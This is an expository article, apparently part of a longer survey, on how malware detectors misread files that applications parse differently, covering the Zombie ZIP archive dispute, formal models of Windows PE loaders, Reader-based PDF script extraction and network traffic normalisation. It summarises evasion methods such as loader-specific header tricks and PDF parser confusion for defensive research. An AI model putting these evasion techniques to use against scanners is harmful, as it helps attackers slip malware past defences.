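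On 9 March, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies handle security flaws, issued a warning about the flaw, numbered CVE-2026-0866. It advised scanner makers to check the stated compression method against the actual contents. It was not yet clear whether ordinary programs could open the file. Tenable's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026) preserves the original description, in which standard tools "may or may not" reveal the payload.

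Further tests settled that question and led to the rejection of the official entry. GCVE (2026) dates the rejection to 18 March, on the grounds that the technique is a form of obfuscation and bypasses no security controls. CERT/CC withdrew its own warning on 24 March. Its *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) attributes the original assessment to a misunderstanding of what the tools built into Windows and Linux can open. It still suggests that scanner makers consider alerting customers to malformed headers, and advises users not to unpack such files with custom tools.

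### Which application counts

Aziz calls this a scanner flaw because the scanner reports no malware when malware is present and easy for an attacker to recover. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, confirmed that ClamAV could not scan the file, but called this a hardening suggestion, not a vulnerability. Maruccia reports in *New "Zombie ZIP" attack can evade most antivirus scanners* that some analysts compare the file to corrupted or encrypted data.

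They disagree mainly about which application to compare the scanner with. If it is an ordinary unarchiver, A(x) contains no malware, because the unarchiver cannot recover any, and a scanner that finds none is correct. If it is Aziz's loader, A(x) is the malware, and nearly every scanner missed it. There is no such dispute about GootLoader, because the application that opens its archives comes with Windows.

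Counting every possible loader as an application would make the scanner's task impossible. For any harmless file and any malware of the same length, someone could write a loader that stores the difference between the two and uses it to turn the harmless file into the malware. Every file would then be malware under some reading, and the scanner would have to flag everything. Only applications likely to be on the protected computer can reasonably count, and on that basis CERT/CC was right to retract its warning.

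Ullrich (2026), in *SANS Stormcast Thursday, March 12th, 2026*, argues for the same conclusion on practical grounds. An attacker who can persuade someone to run a custom loader could instead send encrypted malware, which no scanner could decompress. The archive and loader resemble the carriers with encoded payloads from the 2020 contest, except that the decoding routine is in a separate file. Malwarebytes points out that a scanner can still detect the loader, and the malware once the loader unpacks it. Tom's Hardware is less confident about detecting the loader, because so much ordinary software reads compressed data that a rule against such programs would cause many false alarms.

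Scanners could still check for this mismatch with little extra work. Malwarebytes describes a test by the security researcher Didier Stevens that compares the compressed and uncompressed sizes a ZIP archive records for each file. If the contents are uncompressed, the two sizes should be equal. The test detects the published version of Zombie ZIP, but not the encrypted malware in Ullrich's example.

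A detector also needs a sensible result for files it cannot read. Labelling them harmless lets GootLoader's archives through whenever the unpacker fails, while labelling them harmful blocks downloads that are only damaged. Reporting them as unreadable is more accurate, and a mail server could hold them until someone checks them. However, password-protected archives would get the same label, and many people use them legitimately. These archives are also more useful to an attacker than Zombie ZIP, because any ordinary unarchiver will open them once the victim enters the password, as GoFlateLoader's victims do.

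## Windows versions that load the same program differently

The dispute over Zombie ZIP was about which application a scanner has to match. The answer is simpler for Windows programs, because the loader that comes with Windows determines whether a program starts and which bytes reach memory. An exact copy of this loader would show a detector what the program has to work with when it starts. *Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) examined three versions of the loader in enough detail to test whether such a copy is possible, and found that the versions differ from one another.

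### Writing a loader as a set of constraints

Trial-and-error tests like Jana and Shmatikov's can find disagreements between parsers but can't show that none remain. Nisi and colleagues reverse-engineered the loaders of Windows XP, 7 and 10 by hand. They looked for every point at which a loader can refuse a file, traced each refusal to the bytes that cause it, and wrote the check as a formal constraint. They also modelled memory mapping, meaning which bytes of the file the loader copies to which addresses. The models contain an average of 269 statements, 78 of which are checks that every file must pass.

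A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, can then compare two loaders. Let S₁(x) mean that file x passes all the checks of the first loader, and S₂(x) that it passes all those of the second. The solver searches for a file with

S₁(x) and not S₂(x).

Suppose a file in the invented format from the first section has L bytes of content. A lenient version of the application accepts any n up to L, and a strict version also requires n to be at least 1. A search for files that only the lenient version accepts returns n = 0. A search for files that only the strict version accepts has no solution, which proves something trial and error could not, that the lenient version accepts every file the strict one does.

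Comparing two parsers is undecidable in general, so the models fix the size of the file and follow each loop only up to a set number of repetitions. A result of "no solution" is therefore a proof only within those limits, and only if the models are accurate. Nisi and colleagues tested the models' accuracy in two ways. First, they had the solver generate 172 unusual files at the edge of what the models allow, and every one ran on the Windows version it was made for. Then they applied the models to 2,543 real programs from Chocolatey, a service for installing Windows software. The models predicted that 632 of these would not load on XP, 261 on Windows 7 and 86 on Windows 10. All of those failed to load, and all the others loaded.

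Copying one version of the loader very closely therefore seems possible, but it takes a lot of manual work. The team first tried automated analysis, but existing tools failed because the loader is spread over two parts of Windows and closely tied to the system's memory management.

### Five checks that the Windows versions don't share

The solver found five differences in the checks. Relocations, in the third row, are corrections the loader makes to addresses inside the program if it can't place the program at its preferred address.

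| Irregularity in the file | Windows XP | Windows 7 | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual preferred address in memory | loads | rejects | loads |
| Stated header size too small for where the headers lie | loads | rejects | rejects |
| Relocations meant for another type of processor | loads | loads | rejects |
| Program starts running inside its own headers | loads | rejects | rejects |
| Section table ends beyond the program's stated size in memory | loads | rejects | loads |

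XP enforces none of the five. The table leaves out a more ordinary difference. A program can state the oldest version of Windows it supports, and each loader accepts a different range of values. Nisi and colleagues call their list exhaustive for these models, but explain that their search method doesn't guarantee this. The number of searches needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with the number of checks.

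Even a file that all three versions load can look different in memory. With some layouts, XP copies up to 4 KB from the start of the file, while Windows 7 and 10 stop at the header size given in the file.

The specification allows these differences because it lists constraints that a PE file should meet but doesn't define what a loader should do when a file breaks one. The loaders also depart from the specification in places, although Microsoft maintains both. For example, one header field is supposed to give the operating system version that the program requires, but Nisi and colleagues found no check of it in any of the three loaders.

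### Where ClamAV and other tools depart from Windows

ClamAV is stricter than all three Windows versions in three ways. It requires one of the headers to have at least its standard size, limits the number of sections (apparently because older versions of Windows did), and requires sections to start at regular intervals even in a layout for which Windows skips that check. None of these restrictions matches any of the five differences among the Windows versions.

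These strict checks weaken ClamAV's detection. Windows runs a file that fails one of them, but ClamAV no longer treats it as a fully valid PE file and can't use signatures that depend on the format. Jana and Shmatikov had found that 85% of the signatures in ClamAV's database were fingerprints of individual sections, and that the scanner skipped these signatures when it classified a program as corrupt. Nisi and colleagues altered the headers of real programs to make them fail the checks, without changing what the programs did.

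Nisi and colleagues also found a memory-mapping error shared by ClamAV, YARA and radare2, a tool for taking programs apart. If a program specifies a spacing for its sections that is smaller than a page (the unit in which the processor manages memory), Windows copies the whole file into memory unchanged and ignores the section table. The three tools still use the table. Suppose the table places the section that starts at address 4,096 at position 1,024 in the file. For the content of address 5,000, the tools read byte 1,928 (1,024 + 904), but Windows has put byte 5,000 there. Nisi and colleagues used this difference to hide a program's imports from YARA and selected parts of its code from radare2. Comparing the three tools would not have exposed the error, since all of them make it.

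Overlay removal also relies on the section table. In this layout, Windows maps the supposed overlay too, so it can contain working code, and deleting it breaks the no-loss condition.

Learned detectors also depend on a parser. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) explains that EMBER's structural features come from a parsing library called LIEF. Nisi and colleagues didn't test LIEF, but if it makes a similar error, a classifier using EMBER features would receive some wrong values alongside many correct ones. Delphi Scanner classifies a program by its imports alone, so it would have no other features to use if its parser misread them.

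### Choosing which loader to imitate

Nisi and colleagues conclude that fixing such bugs is not enough, because a tool that matched Windows 10 perfectly would still be wrong about how Windows 7 loads some files. Developers of reverse-engineering tools had always tried to build one flexible parser that covers every version. The team thinks this approach is bound to fail and wants users to be able to choose which loader a tool imitates. In 2021, they knew of no static reverse-engineering tool with that option. They would prefer a formal specification or a public reference loader that new versions of Windows have to follow, but neither would change the versions already in use.

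A scanner installed on one computer can look up the Windows version and choose the matching loader model. A mail server has to consider every version its users might run. The same problem arises with archives, but it is easier here because there are only a few loaders, and they read nearly all files the same way. The server could run all the loader models and examine a file more than once only when their results differ.

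Sandboxes have the same problem, even though they use a real loader. A sandbox with one version of Windows records no behaviour from a program that this version rejects. An attacker can build a program that loads on Windows 10 but looks broken to an analyst using Windows 7, which many sandboxes still ran, according to Nisi and colleagues. SLIFER treats files it can't emulate as harmless, so it would let such a program through unless an earlier stage flagged it.

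Ordinary software also failed to load on some versions. Of the programs from Chocolatey, 10% failed on Windows 7 and 25% on XP, mostly because they were written for newer versions. Nisi and colleagues suggest checking each file against the models, then sending it to a sandbox that can run it, or discarding it if no version would load it.

### Whether to reject ambiguous files

A detector could also avoid the choice by blocking any program that different loaders or tools would treat differently. This is practical only if harmless programs are almost never ambiguous.

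Nisi and colleagues found that three of the 2,543 programs from Chocolatey matched at least one of their discrepancies. All three contained only data, and Windows loads such files by a different procedure with fewer checks, so effectively none matched. With a sample this size, the true share of ambiguous harmless programs could still be around 0.1%. The sample also includes only software that somebody packaged for one service, so it may leave out old or unusual programs.

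The team also searched files submitted to VirusTotal over twelve days in October 2020. Their YARA rules covered the close spacing of sections that causes the mapping error, and all the differences in checks except the one about relocations, which YARA couldn't express. They found 467 matching samples, or roughly one in 11,000, since VirusTotal receives about three million Windows programs a week. At least 20 scanners flagged 73% of the samples, which suggests that most were malware.

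Some of these programs were probably deliberate attempts at evasion. The search found 77 programs with more sections than ClamAV allows, and many of those the team examined by hand were over the limit by exactly one. But up to 92 of the 467 samples were flagged by fewer than five scanners. These may be harmless programs or malware whose evasion worked, and the number of alarms isn't enough to tell which.

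These figures support rejecting samples that use these tricks. Even if all 467 had been harmless, blocking them would have affected fewer than one in 10,000 submissions. The immediate gain is just as small, because so little malware used the tricks and scanners already caught most of it. The main benefit is that attackers could no longer turn to these tricks later, when other methods stop working.

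However, the rule needs a careful definition, because blocking every program that some version of Windows refuses to load would have excluded at least the 632 programs that failed on XP, a quarter of the harmless sample. The rule has to disregard programs that openly require a newer version and exempt files that contain only data. It also covers only known differences, so a file that exploits an unknown difference or a change in a future version of Windows would pass.

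### Why an older study found anomalies in 68% of files

Jana and Shmatikov cited a figure of 68% as an argument against blocking malformed files. That figure and the three matches in 2,543 measure different things, although they seem hard to reconcile.

The 68% comes from *Pimp My PE*, a 2007 conference talk by Sheehan, Hnatiw and colleagues about building a parser for a commercial malware scanner. They counted a file as anomalous if its structure broke the specification or was merely unusual or suspicious. Nisi and colleagues counted only irregularities that make two programs treat a file differently. A wrong value in a field that no loader checks is an anomaly under the 2007 definition, but it doesn't change how any version of Windows loads the file.

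The files differed as well. Sheehan and colleagues had collected about 70,000 malicious programs and 9,000 harmless ones. They don't specify which files the 68% refers to, but a single search for certain anomalies matched 67% of the malicious programs and 1.4% of the harmless ones. The 68% therefore probably reflects malware more than ordinary software, which makes it weaker evidence about false alarms. Still, a 1.4% false alarm rate would be too high for automatic blocking and would have exceeded the limit in the 2020 contest. Rejecting only known ambiguities blocks far fewer harmless programs than rejecting everything unusual.

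Sheehan and colleagues also tried repairing files instead of rejecting them. A normalisation step corrected obviously illegal header values before they could crash the main parser. The first results were promising, but they found that Windows loads many files with such values, including tiny hand-made programs whose headers overlap, so the step had to leave more and more of these values unchanged. In the talk, they advised that "less is more" with normalisation and added, half-jokingly, that none is best.

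### ClamAV and Windows since 2021

Nisi and colleagues reported the errors to ClamAV's developers, who acknowledged them and began working on fixes. The developers already knew about one. Source code from about 2020 by Wu, Kojm and Williams includes a comment, beside the section limit, that Windows has allowed far more sections since Vista. Version 0.103.5 came out after the paper, and a copy hosted by the DragonFly BSD operating system project has the same limit and comment. This is weak evidence about current versions, because 0.103.5 belongs to a long-term support branch that receives few changes. In the release notes for ClamAV 1.5.1, from October 2025, the changes for PE files concern speed and the search for programs embedded in other programs. It is unclear whether the developers have removed the three differences.

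Changing a parser can also break detection rules that depend on it. ClamAV's *Add option to not remove missing sections (PE)* describes a program with four sections, one of which lay entirely outside the file. One of ClamAV's parsers counted four sections and another counted three. When a developer merged the two parsers, a signature meant for programs with exactly three sections began to match this one, so the developer restored the old behaviour as an option. A learned classifier would have the same problem, since a corrected parser can produce different features from those the classifier was trained on.

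Imitating several loaders would also add code that processes hostile files, and such code can have security flaws. In July 2026, ClamAV (2026) fixed an error, present since 2004, in its unpacking code that let a malformed PE file make the scanner write outside the memory allocated for the task.

The newest loader that Nisi and colleagues modelled is from Windows 10 version 1909, and Microsoft released Windows 11 the same week they presented their paper. They published their models and tools so that others could extend them, but nobody appears to have published a comparable model of the Windows 11 loader.

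## PDF files and Adobe Reader's own parser

The formal models of the Windows loader took a lot of manual work, and each new version of Windows can make them outdated. In *Extract Me If You Can*, Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried using Adobe Reader itself to parse PDF files. They modified it to record the scripts it finds in a document, then checked how many of those scripts other tools had missed.

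### Why detectors look for scripts

A PDF file consists mainly of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and images, which refer to one another by number. A cross-reference table gives the position of each object in the file. Objects can contain JavaScript, which a form might use to add up the figures a user enters.

Attackers use JavaScript to exploit flaws in PDF readers. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) lists 27 flaws in Adobe Reader with known exploits. Fifteen of the exploits used JavaScript alone, seven used Flash content, normally together with JavaScript, and five used embedded files, such as malformed images.

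Some detectors ignore the scripts and judge a document by its structure, such as the number and types of its objects. An attacker can mislead them by putting a malicious script into an ordinary document, which keeps most of its harmless structure, an attack called reverse mimicry. Carmony and colleagues therefore argue that a detector has to examine the script itself.

A detector that analyses scripts in a PDF first has to find them, and they may be compressed, encrypted or part of a form that uses an extension of the PDF format. The learned detector PJScan extracts scripts with libpdfjs, which is built on the open-source PDF library Poppler. It then splits each script into tokens, such as names and operators, and compares them with those of known malicious scripts. Two other detectors looked for scripts only next to one or two particular keywords.

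Maiorca and colleagues compare ten learned PDF detectors from 2008 to 2016, none of which used Reader as its parser. They explain that running Reader in a sandbox takes too much computation and is impractical for end users. An earlier system, MPScan, did take scripts directly from Reader, but it worked with only one version, and its developers didn't explain how they found the right place in the program to take them from.

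### Finding three points inside Reader

Reader's source code is not public, and the main component of version 11.0.08 alone has more than 133,000 functions. Carmony and colleagues needed to find the three points in the code where Reader extracts and runs a script, finishes opening a file, and rejects a file. They recorded what Reader did with valid files that contained scripts, valid files without scripts, and files that it rejected. They counted a file as valid if Reader opened it, regardless of whether it followed the PDF specification.

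To find the first point, they searched the recorded memory accesses for the text of known scripts. Reader often processes a script in pieces, so they first joined reads of neighbouring addresses that came from the same part of the program. A function became a candidate if it received the script's text in every recording, and they chose among the candidates with a short manual check.

They found the other two points by comparing which blocks of instructions ran for each kind of file. Let V be the blocks that run exactly once for every valid file without scripts, R the blocks that run for any rejected file, and J the blocks that run after a script has been extracted. The finishing point must then be in

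(V − R) ∩ J.

If V contains blocks 1, 2 and 5, R contains block 2, and J contains blocks 5 and 6, only block 5 qualifies. The failure point is a block that runs exactly once for every rejected file and never for a valid one.

The team then changed Reader to log each script at the first point and to quit at either of the other two. They built one extractor from Reader 9.5.0 and another from 11.0.08. Once they had the method, building an extractor from another version took only a few hours of manual work.

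### Scripts that other tools missed

The researchers ran both extractors and four existing tools on 163,306 PDFs that VirusTotal had received in February 2015. The Reader 11 extractor found scripts in 4,704 of them. They counted a file as malicious if at least 15 VirusTotal scanners flagged it, and 1,443 of the 4,704 met that threshold. The table shows how many of these files each tool wrongly treated as having no script.

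| Tool | All files missed | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| libpdfjs | 435 (9.2%) | 429 (29.7%) |
| jsunpack-n | 151 (3.2%) | 11 (0.8%) |
| Origami | 514 (10.9%) | 434 (30.1%) |
| PDFiD | 800 (17.0%) | 423 (29.3%) |

Carmony and colleagues report that existing tools missed scripts in 10.1% of files on average, and in 22.47% of malicious ones. Without PDFiD, which only searches for keywords and extracts nothing, the averages fall to 7.8% and 20.2%. jsunpack-n did better on malicious files than these averages suggest. Its developers seem to have dealt with many of the tricks that attackers were using, and attackers appear to have deliberately used such tricks in a large share of the malicious files that were missed.

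The Reader-based extractors produced nothing for 546 files in which at least one other tool had found a script. To check whether the extractors had missed these scripts, the team opened the files in the original Reader and searched its memory accesses for them. The search found only fragments, so Reader had apparently not run any of the scripts. Only ten of the 546 files counted as malicious.

### Four reasons for the failures

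Carmony and colleagues examined some of the missed files by hand and traced the failures to four kinds of cause:

- Bugs are programming mistakes by developers who had understood the specification. For example, jsunpack-n crashed on some encrypted documents because of typing errors in the function that computes the key.
- Design errors come from a wrong reading of the specification or from a shortcut. If someone removes the encryption from a document, the old encryption settings can remain in the file as unused leftovers. Two of the tools found such settings and "decrypted" text that was already readable, which turned it into junk.
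- Omissions are features that a tool doesn't support. For example, libpdfjs couldn't read XFA, an extension for interactive forms that can contain scripts.
- Ambiguities are cases that the specification doesn't settle. Every PDF should have a cross-reference table, but if it is missing, Reader and the other tools search the file for objects and build a new one. The specification doesn't tell them how to treat objects that are themselves malformed.

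The number of flaws in a tool is a poor predictor of how many scripts it will miss. Of the twelve flaws that the team lists, eight affect jsunpack-n and only three affect libpdfjs, yet libpdfjs missed 39 times as many malicious files. How often real malware uses the affected features matters more, and an attacker who studies a particular tool can use those features deliberately.

The team tested this with a PDF that contained a working exploit. At first, 30 of 55 scanners on VirusTotal flagged it. After the team combined several of the parser disagreements in the file, none of 57 scanners flagged it and none of the three extractors recovered the script, but the exploit still worked in Reader.

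PDFrate, a learned detector that uses structural features, was harder to evade. Its three models rated the original file 86% to 91% likely to be malicious, and parser confusion alone lowered this only to 66% to 82%. Many of its features, such as file size, don't depend on reading the script. The team then combined parser confusion with reverse mimicry by hiding the exploit in a harmless tax form, and the ratings fell to between 2% and 11%. PDFrate doesn't set a threshold for calling a file malicious, but two of its models rated the altered form safer than the unaltered one.

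### PJScan with a better parser

Carmony and colleagues then replaced libpdfjs in PJScan with their own extractors. They retrained the same kind of classifier, a support vector machine that learns only from malicious examples, on each extractor's output. PJScan can classify a file only if the extractor finds a script in it, so dividing its detection rate by the share of files with an extracted script gives the classifier's detection rate on those files.

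| Extractor | Malicious files tested | Script extracted | Malware detected | Detected when a script was extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpdfjs | 1,453 | 70.3% | 68.3% | 97% |
| Reader 9.5.0 | 1,441 | 99.2% | 96.0% | 97% |
| Reader 11.0.08 | 1,021 | 99.2% | 94.0% | 95% |

The classifier already recognised about 97% of the malicious scripts that reached it. With libpdfjs, even a perfect classifier could have detected only 70.3% of the malware. A better model would therefore have raised the original PJScan's detection rate by at most two percentage points, whereas changing the parser raised it by 28. With the Reader 9.5.0 extractor, the classifier causes most of the remaining misses.

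Carmony and colleagues also attribute the improvement to cleaner training data, since they trained the new versions only on files that Reader could open. There is little sign of this in the last column, although the newly extracted scripts may have been harder to classify. The false alarm rate rose slightly, from 0.18% to 0.32% with Reader 9.5.0 and to 0.20% with Reader 11.

The tests with the new extractors left out files that Reader rejected, because a defender can block these without inconveniencing anyone who uses that version. For Reader 9.5.0, this removed only 12 malicious files and hardly changed the result. For Reader 11, it removed 432, or 30% of the malware. If those files counted as missed, detection would be only about 66%, so the defender has to block them. Reader 11 also rejected 137 of the 3,814 harmless files, some of which might open in another PDF program.

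With the Reader 11 extractor, PJScan also detected all of the team's parser confusion files, as long as its training data included a file with the same malicious content. With the Reader 9.5.0 extractor, it missed the files that used a newer kind of encryption. Reader 9.5.0 itself doesn't support that encryption, so these files pose no threat to its users.

### Versions, delayed scripts and speed

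Each extractor reproduces only the version of Reader it came from. The extractors from versions 9.5.0 and 11.0.08 disagreed on 349 files. In 21 of them, only the 9.5.0 extractor found certain scripts, and in the other 328, only the 11.0.08 extractor did. Most of these files used features that Adobe had added or dropped between the versions. Only two of the 349 were malicious. Both were malformed in ways that made them ambiguous, and the two versions of Reader apparently parsed them differently. Carmony and colleagues therefore recommend their method for organisations that know which versions their staff use. Such organisations can also most easily meet Jana and Shmatikov's conditions for using a real application.

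The extractors log only scripts that run automatically when Reader opens a document. Of the ten malicious files they missed, nine needed the user to do something first, and Reader rejected the tenth. The extractors can also miss a script that runs after a delay, because they stop after a set time. Static tools search for every script in the file, whether or not it runs, so a detector could use both methods.

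Opening files in Reader is slow as well. The extractor took 3.93 seconds per file on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for libpdfjs. At that speed, one machine would need more than seven days for the 163,306 PDFs, while libpdfjs would finish in under three hours. Keeping the virtual machine in memory instead of on a hard drive could save about two of the 3.93 seconds.

### Running the program under attack

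The method also exposes the detector to attack, because it opens each suspicious file in the program the attacker wants to exploit. Carmony and colleagues had to switch off Reader's sandbox, which prevents the program from creating files such as their log. They therefore ran Reader in a virtual machine and restored the machine to a clean state before every file. Malware might detect that the sandbox is off and stay inactive, but it would normally need a script to check, and the extractor would log that script. An exploit in a malformed image needs no script, so it could take control of Reader without leaving anything in the log.

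A recent case shows both the value and the limits of using the real application. EXPMON, which Haifei Li helps develop, opens suspicious files in real programs and monitors what happens. Li's *EXPMON detected sophisticated zero-day fingerprinting attack targeting Adobe Reader users* (2026) describes a PDF, submitted on 26 March, that exploited a Reader flaw Adobe didn't yet know about. Only 5 of 64 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file. EXPMON marked it as suspicious and recommended a manual check, which Li carried out more than a week later. According to Help Net Security's *Adobe issues emergency fix for Acrobat Reader flaw exploited in the wild* (2026), attackers had been using the flaw since November 2025.

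The script in the PDF collected information about the computer and sent it to the attackers' server, which could reply with further malicious code. Li received no such code, possibly because his test computers didn't match the intended targets. Running the right application therefore revealed the first script but not what the attackers would have sent to a real victim. The application's version also matters. Li warns that EXPMON may now miss exploits for Office 2010, because it stopped testing files in that version in January 2026.

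Adobe still patches Reader often. The Japanese news site Security NEXT, in *「Adobe Acrobat/Reader」にセキュリティ更新* (2026), reports that Adobe fixed 32 flaws in Acrobat and Reader on 8 September, 21 of which it rated critical. Each update changes the Reader that an extractor has to match, so a defender may need to find the three points again.

In *PlatPal*, Xu and Kim (2017) open each document in the real application on different platforms and compare its behaviour, without extracting scripts. They assume that a harmless document behaves the same everywhere and an exploit does not. They report no false alarms. Comparing versions of Reader instead of platforms could be less reliable, because 347 of the 349 files on which the two extractors disagreed were harmless.

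### A 2025 detector with its own parser

PDF readers and other software still interpret some files differently (*CrackedPDFs*, 2026). *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the parser failures from 2016 as one reason for building a new kind of detector. The detector translates a PDF into an intermediate representation, a simplified language that describes every object in the same format. Each line gives an object's number, the name of one of its entries, and that entry's type and value. A language model turns each object's lines into a list of numbers, and a second neural network classifies the document from these lists and the references between objects.

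The language model receives only the names and types of the entries. This input can show that an object has an entry for a script and that the entry refers to another object, but it does not include the script itself. The detector therefore does not have to extract scripts, but it still has to find the objects.

For this it relies on Poir, a parser that Liu and colleagues wrote. Poir uses the cross-reference table and also scans the file for objects. It repairs common errors, for example by closing unterminated strings and adding an empty object where a referenced object is missing. On about 65,000 PDFs, Poir never failed. Six existing parsers failed on between 238 and 5,971 files, with Poppler failing on 632.

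This test shows that Poir always produces a result, but not that the result matches Reader's. The stripper for the invented format in the first section also ran without error when it removed everything from a harmful file. Poir's repairs could cause similar mistakes if Reader handles the same errors differently. Maiorca and colleagues explain that PDF readers process only the objects listed in the table, so scanning the whole file can also pick up content that readers ignore. PDF allows objects to be stored inside compressed streams, and Liu and colleagues don't describe how Poir unpacks these. If it doesn't unpack them, the detector misses the objects inside.

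The detector labelled 99.93% of files correctly on an older dataset and wrongly flagged 0.07% of harmless files. Liu and colleagues also tested it on newer files and on working reverse mimicry files made from 500 originals. The table compares two versions of the detector, whose language models were trained on different numbers of PDFs.

| PDFs used to train the language model | Accuracy on newer files | False alarms on newer files | Reverse mimicry files detected |
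|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 94.4% | 8.6% | 42% |
| 65,000 | 96.6% | 4.8% | 100% |

The perfect result against reverse mimicry depends heavily on the larger training set. That set included the newer test files, though without labels marking which were malicious, so the second row may overstate how well the detector would do on files outside its training set. A false alarm rate of 4.8% would also be far too high for a mail server.

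The detector also withstood three other attacks at least 98% of the time. These attacks changed the graph of objects or the numbers that represent them, without producing PDF files. They test the classifier on the assumption that the parser has read the file correctly.

Liu and colleagues did not test parser confusion. Reverse mimicry adds malicious objects to a harmless document but isn't designed to hide them from the parser, so success against it is little evidence of how the defence would handle files that Poir and Reader interpret differently. A suitable test would run Poir on the 2016 attack files and compare the objects it finds with those that Reader uses.

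The detector also leaves attackers an easy way to rewrite a file without changing how Reader parses it. A PDF can replace a letter in a keyword with a numeric code, and Reader treats both spellings as the same keyword. Poir keeps the unusual spellings so that the language model can learn them as signs of malware, but an attacker can use a spelling that never appeared in training. Converting every keyword to its normal spelling would make all the variants look the same to the classifier.

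## Rewriting the input before the application receives it

Like nearly all the cleaning steps described so far, converting the keywords in a PDF to their normal spelling would change only the copy that the detector examines. The user's PDF reader would still open the original. A defender who controls how a file reaches the user, for example at a mail server, can deliver the cleaned version instead.

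### Cleaning a copy or cleaning the delivery

The example here is the harmful file in the invented format with n = 0, k = 0 and the content 9, 9, 8, 10, which only the newer version of the application reads. The table shows what each program reads, depending on what the defender delivers.

| Defence | Detector | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a copy under the older rule, deliver the original | nothing | nothing | 9, 9, 8, 10 |
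| Clean under the older rule, deliver the result | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Clean under the newer rule, deliver the result with n = 4 | 9, 9, 8, 10 | 9, 9, 8, 10 | 9, 9, 8, 10 |

The attack succeeds only in the first row. In the second, the harmful bytes never reach the user, and in the third, the detector flags them. It doesn't matter which rule the cleaner follows, as long as the detector and the user both receive its output.

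Choosing the wrong rule can still destroy a harmless document. If a file has n = 0 and the content 1, 1, 1, 1, a cleaner that follows the older rule delivers an empty file to someone with the newer version. With a cleaned copy, the same parsing error would let malware through. The defender is also more likely to find out about the error when it destroys a document, because users notice and report empty files.

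Let r(x) be the cleaned version of a file x, and let D(y) and A(y) be the content that the detector and the application read in a file y. If the user receives the original, D(r(x)) has to match A(x) for every x that an attacker can construct. If the user receives the cleaned version, D(y) has to match A(y) only for the files y that the cleaner can produce, and the defender controls which files those are.

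In the invented format, the cleaner could add k to every byte, set k to zero and set n to the true length. Both versions of the application then read the file the same way, and even the crude detector, which ignores n and k, reads it correctly. The defender no longer has to reproduce how every application treats malformed files, a task Jana and Shmatikov considered difficult.

### Insertion and evasion in network traffic

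Security researchers developed this approach for network traffic around 2000. A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic of many computers and raises an alarm when it recognises an attack. It usually inspects copies of the packets (the small units in which data travels) while the originals continue to their destination. The receiving computer reassembles the packets into a message, and the detection system has to do the same.

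Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described two ways to make a network monitor and the receiving computer interpret the same traffic differently. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the computer rejects, so it reads content that the computer ignores. In an evasion attack, the computer accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so the monitor misses content that the computer receives. Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but creates more opportunities for evasion. They tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all four vulnerable to both attacks.

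Some of these failures were ordinary bugs, such as not verifying a checksum. Others remain even if the monitor's parser is perfect, because the packets don't contain the necessary information. For example, a computer that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept, and the monitor can't easily detect this.

Overlapping fragments cause a similar problem. A packet that is too large for part of the network can travel in fragments, each marked with its position in the whole. If two fragments contain different data for the same position, the receiving computer has to choose between them. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at the word "gold", and these two fragments arrive:

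| Arrival | Positions | Text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6–9 | cold |
| Second | 1–6 | keep g |

Both fragments supply a letter for position 6. A computer that keeps the older data reads "keep cold", and one that keeps the newer data reads "keep gold". If the monitor keeps the older data and the computer keeps the newer, the message gets through without an alarm. Reversing the monitor's rule creates the same problem for computers that keep the older data. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux and several other systems kept the newer data in some kinds of overlap.

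The monitor could follow both readings, as a scanner could with an ambiguous archive. But each conflict can double the number of readings, so ten conflicting letters could produce 1,024. An attacker can easily send enough conflicts to overwhelm the monitor.

### A normaliser in the path of the traffic

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposed a traffic normaliser, which all incoming packets must pass through before they reach the monitor and the internal network. It reassembles fragments and forwards a single consistent packet. In the example, the monitor and the receiving computer both get "keep cold" or both get "keep gold". This doesn't harm honest senders, because their fragments don't normally contradict each other.

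They looked for other ambiguities by going through the packet headers field by field and asking how an attacker could exploit each possible value. They identified 73 normalisations, and their program, norm, performed 54 of them. They recommend normalising everything they know how to normalise correctly, even where no attack is known, because this can stop attacks that nobody has thought of.

The normaliser therefore changes much harmless traffic. On a recording of 100,000 packets from a research laboratory's internet connection, norm made about 112,000 changes. Most were simple, such as clearing a field that the site didn't use.

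### Memory, speed and side effects

A normaliser stores fragments until the packet is complete. It also stores data that the recipient hasn't yet acknowledged, so that it can recognise a second copy that contradicts the first. An attacker can try to fill this memory by sending fragments of packets that are never completed. Handley and colleagues limit the space for fragments and discard the oldest ones when that space is full. During an attack, their normaliser, norm, records a new connection only once a computer on the internal network has taken part in it.

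If a passive monitor is overloaded or crashes, traffic continues without inspection. The normaliser can instead hold back whatever it can't process, although an attacker may then be able to force it to drop legitimate connections.

Restarts are also a problem, because the normaliser loses its records while connections are still open. The TCP/IP scrubber, a similar device from the same period, cut off every open connection when it restarted. When norm receives an incoming packet for a connection it has no record of, it instead removes the data and forwards the rest to the internal computer as a probe. If the computer confirms that the connection exists, norm starts tracking it, and the sender retransmits the missing data.

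This doesn't recover everything. Two computers can agree at the start of a connection to have more data in transit at once, and a restarted normaliser can't determine what they agreed. It must either save its records permanently or prevent such agreements, which slows fast long-distance connections.

Handley and colleagues measured speed on a 1.1 GHz PC that cost less than $1,000. They processed recorded traffic in memory, so their figures exclude the time to receive and send packets.

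| Test | Packets per second | Megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Copying packets without checks | 727,270 | 2,856 |
| Ordinary traffic, all checks | 101,000 | 397 |
| The same traffic, every TCP packet duplicated | 60,220 | 236 |
| The same traffic in tiny fragments, badly out of order | 4,829 | 19 |

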